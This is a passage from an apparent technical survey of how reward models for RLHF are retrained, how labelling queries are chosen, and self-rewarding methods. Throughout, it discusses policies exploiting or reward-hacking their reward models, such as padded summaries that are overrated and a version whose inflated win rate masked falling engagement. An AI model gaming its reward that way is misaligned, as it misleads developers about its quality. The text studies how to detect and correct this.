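Repeating the full design of Wolf and colleagues with human labellers would require new labels for every version and seed. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, trained with 70-billion-parameter reward models and comparisons by human annotators.

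Successive reward models were tested on several batches of comparisons. Each model had been trained on all the batches up to its date. The table gives each model's accuracy on comparisons that annotators made between responses within existing conversations.

| Latest training batch | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
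| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy was poor on each new batch and recovered once it had trained on that batch. Its accuracy on older batches fell little or not at all, which supports keeping old labels. The pattern was similar when annotators held their own conversations with the characters, with accuracy of 50–55% on future batches and 61–67% on the newest batch each model had trained on.

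The policy's movement may not be the main reason for the drop. If it were, the September model should have become steadily less accurate as later policies moved further away, but it was about equally accurate on all three later batches. The annotators' questions and the product's features also changed over time. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences.

Meta also compared two policies trained from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and one on prompts from conversations with earlier models. Training on the newer prompts increased user engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This is evidence for updating the prompts as well as the labels.

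A policy could still exploit its reward model after many rounds of retraining. Version 12's win rate against the previous version on user conversations, as estimated by the reward model, rose to 70.7%, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Yet the breadth of engagement hardly changed, and its depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then capped this win rate at 65%, and the next three versions restored the upward trend in engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement, but the study had no parallel series with a frozen reward model for comparison. Engagement is also only a proxy for whether the conversations were good for users.

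### What a gold reward model leaves out

The simulations treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, even for behaviour unlike anything in its training data, but the gold model is itself a learned reward model and can suffer from the same distribution shift. If a policy 200 nats from its starting point produces text that both models overrate, the experiment will count this as an improvement. Both models are also language models, so the gold model's preferences may be easier for the smaller model to learn than a person's.

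Human judges are also less consistent than simulated ones. In a separate test by Nie and colleagues, trained reward models matched a randomly chosen annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, but matched about 71% of the choices on which three annotators were unanimous. Asghari and colleagues imitated some of this inconsistency by sampling each simulated choice using the probabilities given by the gold scores.

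Judges' random mistakes do less harm than their systematic ones. If judges pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores that response ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, points higher. The gap may be the wrong size, but the order is right. If judges prefer a fluent false answer to a correct one 60% of the time, the reward model scores the false answer about 0.41 points higher. More labels from the same judges make that wrong estimate more precise, and retraining on a newer policy's responses does not correct it.

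## Which new behaviour should be labelled, and when?

Judges can look at only a tiny part of what an agent does, so a developer who retrains a reward model has to choose which behaviour to show them. The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person provides a few hundred bits an hour. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 5,000 labels took about five hours. At the US minimum wage, this would have cost about $36, more than the $25 spent on computing for a whole Atari run.

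### Random samples from the current policy

The simplest rule is to draw clips or responses at random from the policy's current output. Each kind of behaviour then gets labels in proportion to how often it occurs, which suits the current policy because errors on common behaviour matter most. Random samples are also useful for testing, because the reward model's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the current policy, unlike its accuracy on pairs that a developer picked for being difficult.

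Random sampling is likely to miss rare behaviour. If a policy produces a response that the reward model overrates once in every 10,000 attempts, 500 random comparisons have about a 90% chance of missing it. Training could then make that response common before the next round of labelling.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

To learn more from each label, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. Each model predicted which clip a person would prefer, and the person labelled the pairs whose predictions varied most across the models. Suppose the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. The variance is about 0.11, and either answer will contradict one model's confident prediction. If all three predict 50%, they rate the clips about equally good,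 so the variance is zero and the pair goes unlabelled.

Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random choice, and the extra reward models slowed each update, so they went back to choosing clips at random.

One likely reason is that reward models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. In the summary example, every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the early labels, and gradient descent never changes the difference between the two weights. Three models that start from (0, 0.1), (0, 0) and (0.1, 0) therefore end at (0.45, 0.55), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45). They score six sentences of padding at 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7, although the true reward is −6. Resampling the early labels doesn't help, since the same weights fit every resample.

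The disagreement points to the right place, because the three models agree exactly on every early summary and differ on the padding. But the standard deviation of their scores there is only about 0.25 points, while the error is about 9 points. In a real network, chance differences between the models elsewhere could easily be larger than 0.25 points, and the labels could go there instead.

Choosing queries by disagreement has worked better when the behaviour comes from a fixed set of recordings. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained both the reward model and the policy entirely from recordings. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Disagreement queries scored 93.5 in a small maze, against 78.2 for random queries, and scored higher than random queries on 14 of 16 datasets.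 On a traffic-merging task they scored lower, at 89.0 against 110.1. However, each figure averages only three runs, and on many of these datasets a policy trained with every reward set to zero did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Labels close to the current policy

Comparing two clips can provide a lot of information about the reward in general but be of no use to the agent now if the clips show behaviour it has given up. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that systems such as *PEBBLE* waste many labels this way because they draw pairs from a long history of stored experience. In their example, an agent has to cross a square to a goal in the far corner, with only eight comparisons of five-step clips to learn from. When clips were chosen at random from the agent's history or by disagreement, most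 came from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when the clips showed its latest movements.

Their remedy, which takes a few lines of code, is to draw pairs at random from the agent's most recent trajectories, usually the last 10 instead of the last 100. Their full method, QPA, also takes half of each policy-training batch from the same recent trajectories and cuts every labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs. The table gives average scores over five runs, with *PEBBLE* choosing its pairs by disagreement.

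| Task | Labels | *PEBBLE* | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |

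The advantage was largest with the fewest labels. On a door-opening task with 3,000 labels, it was small (84% success against 80%) and well within the variation between runs.

These figures combine three changes, but Hu and colleagues also added the new query rule to *PEBBLE* on its own, and scores rose considerably on all three tasks they tried. Drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the agent's full history lowered its scores.

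An error bound gives the reasoning. Let ε be the reward model's average error under the current policy's occupancy distribution. Let α be the average error the agent makes when it estimates its future rewards from that reward model. Then

$$\text{average error in estimated value} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward error ε of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the estimated value. Labels on behaviour the policy no longer shows may do little to reduce ε. But the bound covers only the estimated value of what the agent already does, and to improve, the agent must also estimate the value of actions it rarely takes.

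Query-policy misalignment probably doesn't explain the disappointing results of 2017 and 2018. Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips from the latest stretch of play, and the agents of Christiano and colleagues learned from fresh experience, so both rules already selected from recent behaviour. Shared errors in the ensemble are a better explanation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn only from fresh experience don't have this misalignment. Language-model developers who sample new responses in every round don't have it either, so they have little to gain from this rule.

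### Sending the agent where the reward is uncertain

Choosing among existing clips can't help with behaviour that the agent never shows. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change what the agent does. Their method, RUNE, pays the agent a bonus wherever an ensemble of reward models disagrees:

$$R_t(s,a) = \operatorname{mean}_i\, r_i(s,a) + \lambda_t\, \operatorname{std}_i\, r_i(s,a), \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

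The agent goes to uncertain places, the program takes clips there, and labelling those clips reduces both the disagreement and the bonus. Liang and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.05 and kept each reward between −1 and 1, so the bonus could never exceed 0.05 per step. The bonus also shrank over time because λ decayed. At ρ = 0.0001, one of three decay rates they tried, λ halves about every 6,900 steps.

Adding RUNE to *PEBBLE* raised a simulated robot arm's success rate from 80% to 90% on a sweeping task with 5,000 labels, and from 86% to 99% at closing a window with 500. With RUNE, the agents also learned faster than those given bonuses for visiting unfamiliar situations, since those bonuses ignore what people prefer. However, each result came from only five runs. Success at closing a door with 500 labels rose from 80% to 100%, but the variation reported for the 80% matches one failed run out of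 five.

The theory of exploration explains why such a bonus can work. Let r(x) be the true reward of some behaviour x and r̂(x) its estimate, and suppose we know a margin w(x) that the error never exceeds. An optimistic agent chooses the behaviour x̂ with the highest r̂ + w. If x* is the best behaviour, then

$$r(x^*) \;\le\; \hat r(x^*) + w(x^*) \;\le\; \hat r(\hat x) + w(\hat x) \;\le\; r(\hat x) + 2w(\hat x)$$

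The agent therefore falls short of the best behaviour by at most 2w(x̂). If that margin is small, the agent is already doing nearly as well as it can, but if it is large, labelling the agent's current behaviour will teach the reward model a lot. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so in preference learning the margin has to apply to a difference, such as the reward of x minus that of a fixed baseline response.

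In the earlier example, the reward model scores the concise summary at 1.5 and the familiar two-sentence version at 2, although the concise one is better. Optimism can lead the agent to write the concise summary anyway, so that the judges see it. With a margin of 2 on the concise summary and almost none on the familiar one, the optimistic scores are 3.5 and about 2. But the padded summary is overrated by 9 points, so its margin must be at least 9 and its optimistic score at least 12. The agent would therefore write padding first, and optimistic agents often try bad behaviour before they find good behaviour.

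Nobody has a reliable margin w for a large neural network. RUNE uses the ensemble's spread instead, but the guarantee doesn't carry over because the spread can be much smaller than the error. In the padding example, the spread was about 0.25 and the error was 9. *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, cited earlier on slow learning under a weak KL penalty, proposes a method for language models that needs no explicit margin. It adds a term to the policy's training objective that makes responses typical of the reference policy less likely, which has the effect of optimism. The paper proves that the method can find a near-optimal policy even if the reference policy rarely produces good responses. The proof assumes that some single distribution covers reasonably well everything the candidate policies might do. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that developers don't need a bonus when the KL penalty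 is strong.

### Deliberate searches for wrong scores

Policy training in effect searches for behaviour that the reward model overrates. A developer can run a similar search deliberately and repair the reward model before a policy exploits it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this for language models with a method called REFORM, which also looks for underrated responses.

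The search for an underrated response starts from a policy trained to follow people's preferences. At each step, it considers the policy's five most probable next tokens and favours those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text reasonably fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. The search for an overrated response starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score. A good variant counts as a failure if it scores below the bad response in the original pair, and a bad variant counts as one if it scores above the good response. In one case, the reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, and 2.1 to an answer that helped with an attack on a financial institution.

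Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expect to have the most influence on training. Adding the corrected failures enlarged the datasets by about 10%. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and tested it on responses that another language model had padded, misspelled, capitalised or made repetitive. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by three and nine pairs out of 512.

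Continuing to train the old reward model on the failures alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset from 68.8% to 51.5%, which is close to guessing. A reward model needs its ordinary labels along with the corrections.

The labels for the new pairs came from the policy that produced each variant, not from human judges, so a variant that has stopped being good or bad gets the wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest sending such responses to human judges, which would make REFORM a rule for choosing what to label. They don't expect to find every failure, and many of those they find may be responses that no policy would ever give. *ARES* (2026) describes a method that searches for weaknesses in the language model and its reward model together, repairs the reward model, and then uses the repaired model to retrain the language model.

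### New ground or the current policy?

Hu and colleagues recommend labelling behaviour from the current policy, while RUNE and the theory of exploration support labelling behaviour whose reward is unknown. The choice depends on how many labels there are and what the reward model is for. Spreading 100 labels evenly over 50 kinds of behaviour gives each kind two. Using them only on the five kinds that the current policy shows gives each of those 20, which cuts the random error in their estimated rewards to about a third. But the other 45 kinds then get no labels, and one of them may be the best.

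Labelling behaviour close to the current policy's works when small improvements lead towards the goal. The walking and running robots are an example, since a robot that moves a little faster gets a little more reward. The approach also works when the reward model will soon get more labels. On some tasks QPA's progress stalled once labelling stopped, as we'd expect if the reward model was accurate only for behaviour close to what had been labelled.

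Wider coverage is better when the good behaviour lies beyond a stretch of worse behaviour, or when someone will reuse the reward model to train a new agent. It also makes sense for a policy trained from recordings, because such a policy has no current behaviour to stay close to and may end up anywhere in the data. This may be why disagreement did comparatively well for Shin and colleagues.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the agent can explore while the judges label whatever it is doing now. QPA keeps its queries close to the current policy, but its learning algorithm rewards the policy for acting randomly. When Hu and colleagues removed that reward, performance suffered.

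In principle a single quantity settles the question, the expected value of information, which Christiano and colleagues named as the ideal basis for choosing queries. If V(π) is the expected true reward of policy π given what is known so far, the value of a question is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_\pi V(\pi \mid \text{answer})\Big] - \max_\pi V(\pi)$$

Suppose a driving program is 60% sure that its passenger prefers the left lane, and it scores 1 for choosing the preferred lane and 0 for the other. Without asking, it can expect to score 0.6. With a truthful answer it scores 1, so the question is worth 0.4. If the program were 99% sure, the question would be worth only 0.01. A question about a closed lane is worth nothing, however unsure the program is of the passenger's opinion. Disagreement measures only the uncertainty, and closeness to the current policy is a rough guide to whether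 the answer will affect what the agent does. Calculating a question's full value requires finding the best policy for every possible answer, which takes far too much computation for a large network.

### What labelling after the fact assumes

When judges label what an agent has done, the correction comes after the mistake. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, argues that retraining is still a sufficient answer to distribution shift if no single decision matters much. The system may behave badly for a while after the situation changes, but developers who keep retraining it on new data will eventually correct it, and the total harm from the delay will be small.

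Christiano compares the argument to a regret bound from the theory of online learning. Suppose a system makes T decisions, suffers a loss ℓₜ at each, and adjusts its parameters θ by gradient descent after each one. If the losses are convex with slopes no steeper than G, and no two allowed settings of the parameters are further apart than D, then a suitable step size guarantees

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta) \;\le\; DG\sqrt{T}$$

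With DG = 1, a system that makes 10,000 decisions loses at most 100 more in total than the best fixed parameters would have, or 0.01 per decision. This holds however the situations change. But DG is also the most that a single decision can lose compared with any other setting of the parameters. If one decision can lose a million, DG is at least a million, and the bound for 10,000 decisions grows to 100 million or more. The guarantee is therefore only useful when the stakes are already low. Christiano adds that people usually can't prove much like this for neural networks.

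A longer delay between batches of labels allows more harm before a correction. In the Atari runs of Ibarz and colleagues, about 1.2 million steps passed between batches of human labels, so a mistake that the agent made once every thousand steps would have happened about 1,200 times before anyone could correct it. This does no harm in a video game, but if a robot breaks something each time, even one such mistake may be too many. Training in a simulator usually meets the low-stakes condition, and so does training on responses that only judges and reward models will read. An agent that spends money, deletes files or drives a car may not meet it.

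Asking a person before the agent acts removes the delay. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) built a robot controller that can ask a person to choose between two actions. At every step it estimates the value of information from the best available question, and it asks only if that value exceeds a set threshold. In a driving simulation it scored higher than controllers that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain, while asking fewer questions. To make the calculation manageable, Myers and colleagues trained the controller beforehand on a family of tasks with known rewards. The person's answers only identify which of these tasks applies, so the controller would not recognise a preference outside that family.

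### Labelling imagined behaviour

Judges can also label behaviour that no agent has tried. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), by Reddy and colleagues, introduced ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It starts with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and uses it to compose imagined behaviour. A person labels this behaviour, and the program retrains an ensemble of reward models and composes more. The agent acts on the learned reward only after this process ends.

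The program composes its queries with four aims. It looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward to find what the reward models overrate, and behaviour with a low predicted reward to find what they underrate. It also looks for behaviour on which the models disagree and behaviour unlike earlier queries. Random samples from a policy would rarely include underrated behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game. Its reward models worked better than those of earlier methods when the agent started from unfamiliar positions. They also learned to recognise unsafe states without the agent having to visit those states for labelling, and ReQueST corrected reward hacking before the agent was deployed.

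ReQueST depends on an accurate world model. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which uses ReQueST as a comparison, notes that the original world model was learned by randomly sampling the environment. Random actions reach few situations, so the world model faces its own distribution shift when it has to predict skilled or dangerous behaviour. If it wrongly predicts that a dropped cup will survive the fall, the judge may approve of dropping cups, which is correct for the imagined scene but teaches the reward model something false about the real one. Random sampling can also cause damage, so ReQueST is safest where someone can collect the world model's data harmlessly.

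A developer needs no world model to have single responses from a language model labelled. The response is the whole behaviour, so the developer can generate it and show it to judges without anyone acting on it. REFORM takes advantage of this.

Physical robots can also avoid risk by learning from recordings. Shin and colleagues started with recordings of a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze. Labels on short stretches of these recordings were enough to teach it to circle the maze counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit. In another maze, it learned from 25 queries to take a longer route around an area the supervisor wanted it to avoid. This method needs neither new actions nor a simulator, but judges can label only behaviour that appears in the recordings.

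### When the judges cannot tell

Choosing the right behaviour to label helps only if people can judge it, and often they can. In one test by Hu and colleagues, a program that simulated a human judge compared only speed, so it ranked a robot sliding forward while lying down above one standing still. A person can see that lying down is not a step towards running, and the robot trained on human labels moved more naturally.

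Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play the game Qbert using either simulated or human labels. The agent trained on simulated labels eventually played about as well as one trained on the game's score, but the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate, though they didn't test this. Differences between labellers or an uneven labelling rate could also have contributed.

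If confusion only makes judges less reliable, more labels can compensate, but the price rises quickly. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, a judge who is right with probability q supplies this many bits per comparison:

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A label carries 0.53 bits of information if the judge is right 90% of the time and 0.03 bits if the judge is right 60% of the time, so about 18 of the weaker judge's labels carry as much information as one of the better judge's. Labels from a judge who is right 50% of the time don't help, however many there are. Below 50%, as with judges who prefer a fluent falsehood, more labels do harm. Giving judges more context may help when collecting more labels doesn't. Christiano and colleagues found longer Atari clips easier to compare because they gave more context.

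Hu and colleagues let people skip difficult pairs. This keeps guesses out of the data, but it leaves the reward model's scores for the behaviour in those pairs dependent on how the network generalises from other labels. Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models makes this worse, because without a new label the models go on disagreeing about the same behaviour, and the program keeps selecting pairs that the judge will skip.

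## Can the reward model keep up without new human labels?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model without new ones. Some methods reuse the old labels, some give the reward model information about the current policy, and others have models produce the new labels. All of these can improve a policy, but finding out whether people like a new kind of behaviour still requires some evidence about that behaviour. The methods differ mainly in where that evidence comes from.

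### Reweighting the old labels

Some early comparisons are more relevant to the current policy than others. If the policy now writes long summaries, the early comparisons between long summaries matter most. Ackermann and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model on the early comparisons, but weight each one by how likely the current policy is to produce that pair. They call this off-policy corrected reward modelling.

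The weights come from rewriting an average. Suppose the starting policy ρ produced the labelled responses, π is the current policy, and ℓ(A, B) is the reward model's expected loss on a pair of responses to a prompt x. The average loss on the current policy's pairs is

$$\sum_{A,B} \pi(A \mid x)\,\pi(B \mid x)\,\ell(A,B) = \sum_{A,B} \rho(A \mid x)\,\rho(B \mid x)\; \underbrace{\frac{\pi(A \mid x)\,\pi(B \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)\,\rho(B \mid x)}}_{w(A,B)}\; \ell(A,B)$$

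The right-hand side is an average over the old pairs, so a developer can estimate it from existing labels. The fraction w is called the importance weight. If the current policy produces A three times as often as the starting policy did, and B half as often, the comparison counts 1.5 times. The derivation assumes the prompts and judges stay the same, so the weights don't correct for a change in what users ask. Computing the weights also requires the starting policy's probabilities, so a developer can't use labels on responses from an unknown model.

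Reweighting helps when the reward model is too simple to fit the true reward over the whole range of data. In the earlier example, a summary of x sentences had a true reward of 6x − x², and the reward model could represent only straight lines. If the early summaries are spread evenly from zero to eight sentences, the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per sentence. If the policy now writes only six to eight sentences, the weights remove the shorter summaries, and the best-fitting line falls by 8 points per sentence, which is the right slope for the current policy and requires no new labels.

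The method can't help with the padding example, where the mistaken reward model already fits every early label perfectly, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever the importance weight. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every response some positive probability, so the formula is always valid in principle. But a very unlikely response will probably never appear in a real dataset.

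Rare responses cause problems even when they appear in the early data. Suppose the current policy draws half its responses from a region that contained 1 in 1,000 of the early responses. A quarter of its pairs then have both responses in that region, but 100,000 early pairs would contain only 0.1 such pairs on average. If one does appear, its weight is about 250,000, more than three times the weight of all the other pairs combined, so one careless label could determine much of the reward model.

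Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained model's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

where W is the largest weight, N the number of labels, C the largest possible loss and 𝔑_N a measure of the reward model's flexibility. Both terms in brackets typically shrink like 1/√N, so a tenfold increase in W requires about a hundred times as many labels for the same guarantee.

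To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights in their language-model experiments. If r is the original weight, they used

$$\left(\frac{r}{0.9 + 0.1\,r}\right)^{0.001}$$

This weight cannot exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that has become a billion times less likely still keeps 98% of its weight. The flattened method therefore trains on almost the same data as before.

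Retraining still produced better policies. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries, measured with the gold model and averaged over three seeds, rose from 62.9% with a frozen reward model to 73.6% with two retrainings. Retraining increased the computing time by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes. In a longer single run the gains levelled off, with win rates of 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% after the third, fourth and fifth stages of policy training.

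Weights this close to 1 probably explain little of the improvement. In the single-run test described earlier, most of it came from moving the reference policy for the KL penalty. The rest may come from retraining, since a newly trained network can have different errors from the one the policy learned to exploit. A run with every weight set to 1 would test this, but the published ablations don't include one. Exponents up to 30 times larger brought no consistent improvement. The toy task with actions on a plane is better evidence for reweighting. Ackermann and colleagues used the unflattened weights there, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The starting policy already sampled most of the plane, so the old data covered the relevant regions.

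Less frequent retraining also worked better in the language-model tests. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value network, which predicts future reward during policy training, goes out of date each time the reward model changes. They reset the network after each change, but it was still inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 samples.

### Using the policy's hidden states

A reward model normally receives only the text of a response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also gives it the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the policy computes as it processes that text. These change during training, so they carry information about the current policy that the text does not.

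In the R2M method, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the program stores the policy's final-layer hidden states for every token. An attention layer combines these with the reward model's representation of the response, and a scoring head turns the result into a score. At first the score depends only on the reward model's representation. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the share from the hidden states rises to 40% shortly before the middle of training.

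After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. This changes only the attention layer and the scoring head, so it adds little computation. Late in training, responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, so a second term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

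Huang and colleagues tested R2M on chat and on summarizing Reddit posts. For chat, they used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives win rates, with the chat figures adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Chat, 8-billion-parameter policy | Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
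| Scoring head retrained, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no retraining | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4%, so the hidden states do contain useful information. They may help distinguish exploitative responses from normal ones. When Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand, the hidden states of exploitative responses had an average similarity of 0.67 to each other but only 0.45 to those of normal responses.

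However, a difference between two groups doesn't show which one people prefer, so R2M relies on the reward model's existing ranking. In the padding example, the reward model scores padding above a good summary, so R2M would label the padding as the winner and train the reward model to prefer it more strongly. Huang and colleagues argue that the second loss term amplifies only real differences in quality, but the term depends only on the scores. Random errors may cancel out over many responses, but a consistent preference for padding would not.

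The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of 1,024 labelled pairs nevertheless rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with the 8-billion-parameter policy. Some of the information behind this gain probably came from the policy, which developers had already trained to follow instructions. R2M can transfer what a policy has learned about preferences to the reward model, but it adds no judgements of the policy's new behaviour. Its error bound has the same distribution-shift term as the bound for a frozen reward model.

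### Treating the newer policy as the better one

Another source of labels is the training process itself. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a policy improves when it trains on the reward model's scores, and use that assumption to label new pairs. One cycle works as follows:

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the policy trains to prefer a high-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.
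2. The old and new policies each answer another set of prompts, and the program labels the new policy's response as the better one.
3. The program discards pairs in which the current reward model scores the new response much lower than the old one.
4. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, together with some of its own earlier rankings.

An 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1% after two policy updates, with the reward model retrained between them. With a fixed reward model, the win rate reached 47.2% after three policy updates, even though they used more training prompts. Retraining also raised the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The retrained reward model was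 also better at training a different policy.

These labels can correct some of the reward model's mistakes because they don't always match its ranking. If the new policy is better overall, its response is often better even when the reward model slightly prefers the old one. When Shi and colleagues trained the reward model only on its own rankings, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.3 points lower.

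The assumption fails when the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. If the old policy writes two facts in two sentences and the new one writes six sentences of padding, the program labels the padding as better. The pair passes the filter because the reward model also scores the padding higher.

Shi and colleagues saw this assumption fail when they extended training to four policy updates. In the fourth, the reward model scored the new policy's responses higher 57.7% of the time, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.9% to 40.3%. They stop training when this share drops below 60%, which caught this case. But the reward model's scores don't establish that 60% is the right threshold, and only an outside judge showed that the policy had become worse. A small human check could replace that judge, since comparing about 400 pairs would estimate a win rate to within about 5 percentage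 points. The method's convergence proof offers little reassurance, because it assumes that the automatic labels are unbiased.

### Models that judge their own answers

A language model can also be its own reward model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, three times. The researchers averaged the three scores and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The improved model then produced and scored the next set of answers.

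The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44% over the three iterations. It also became better at judging answers. But Yuan and colleagues found no gain in some areas, including mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew. They expected the improvement to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also says existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics.

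In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later measured what happens when the self-made labels are wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on safety questions, with GPT-5 as the outside judge. At the start, the model's judgements agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three iterations of self-rewarding improved its answers. They then reversed some of the correct labels, which lowered the agreement to 72.1%.

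Training continued in two ways after an identical first update. By the third iteration, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. With agreement reduced to 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points respectively. Updating the judge did harm here because the updates came from its own mistakes. Retraining the reward model helped in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, where an outside gold model supplied the labels.

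Majority voting is a simpler form of self-judgement. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows an extreme case on difficult competition mathematics, where nearly all the majority answers were wrong from the start. As training continued, the model began giving almost the same answer every time, and its accuracy fell to zero.

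Training on a model's own rewards can also fail after a promising start. *SeRL* (2025) reports that, without the method's usual filter for question difficulty, the model's self-assigned reward kept rising while its accuracy on a mathematics test dropped sharply after about 100 training steps. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, where a developer most needs good labels.

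Theory supports self-rewarding only under particular conditions. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for a model that scores each response by the logarithm of the probability it already gives that response. Under the ideal-policy formula, with the current policy as the reference and β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A model that starts with 60% on one answer and 40% on another puts 69% on the first after one round and 96% after three. This helps if the model already tends to be right, but it can't correct the model when the less likely answer is the right one.

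### Agreement between models that share a mistake

Developers often check automatic labels by looking for agreement between the labeller and the reward model. How much this tells them depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 80% of pairs. The odds that the reward model is right, given that the labeller agrees with it, are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

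If the reward model and the labeller make independent errors, the labeller agrees 80% of the time when the reward model is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement is then four times as likely when the reward model is right, so it raises the probability of a correct answer from 80% to 94%. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and the probability stays at 80%. If both overrate a particular kind of response, they can agree on it every time and always be wrong.

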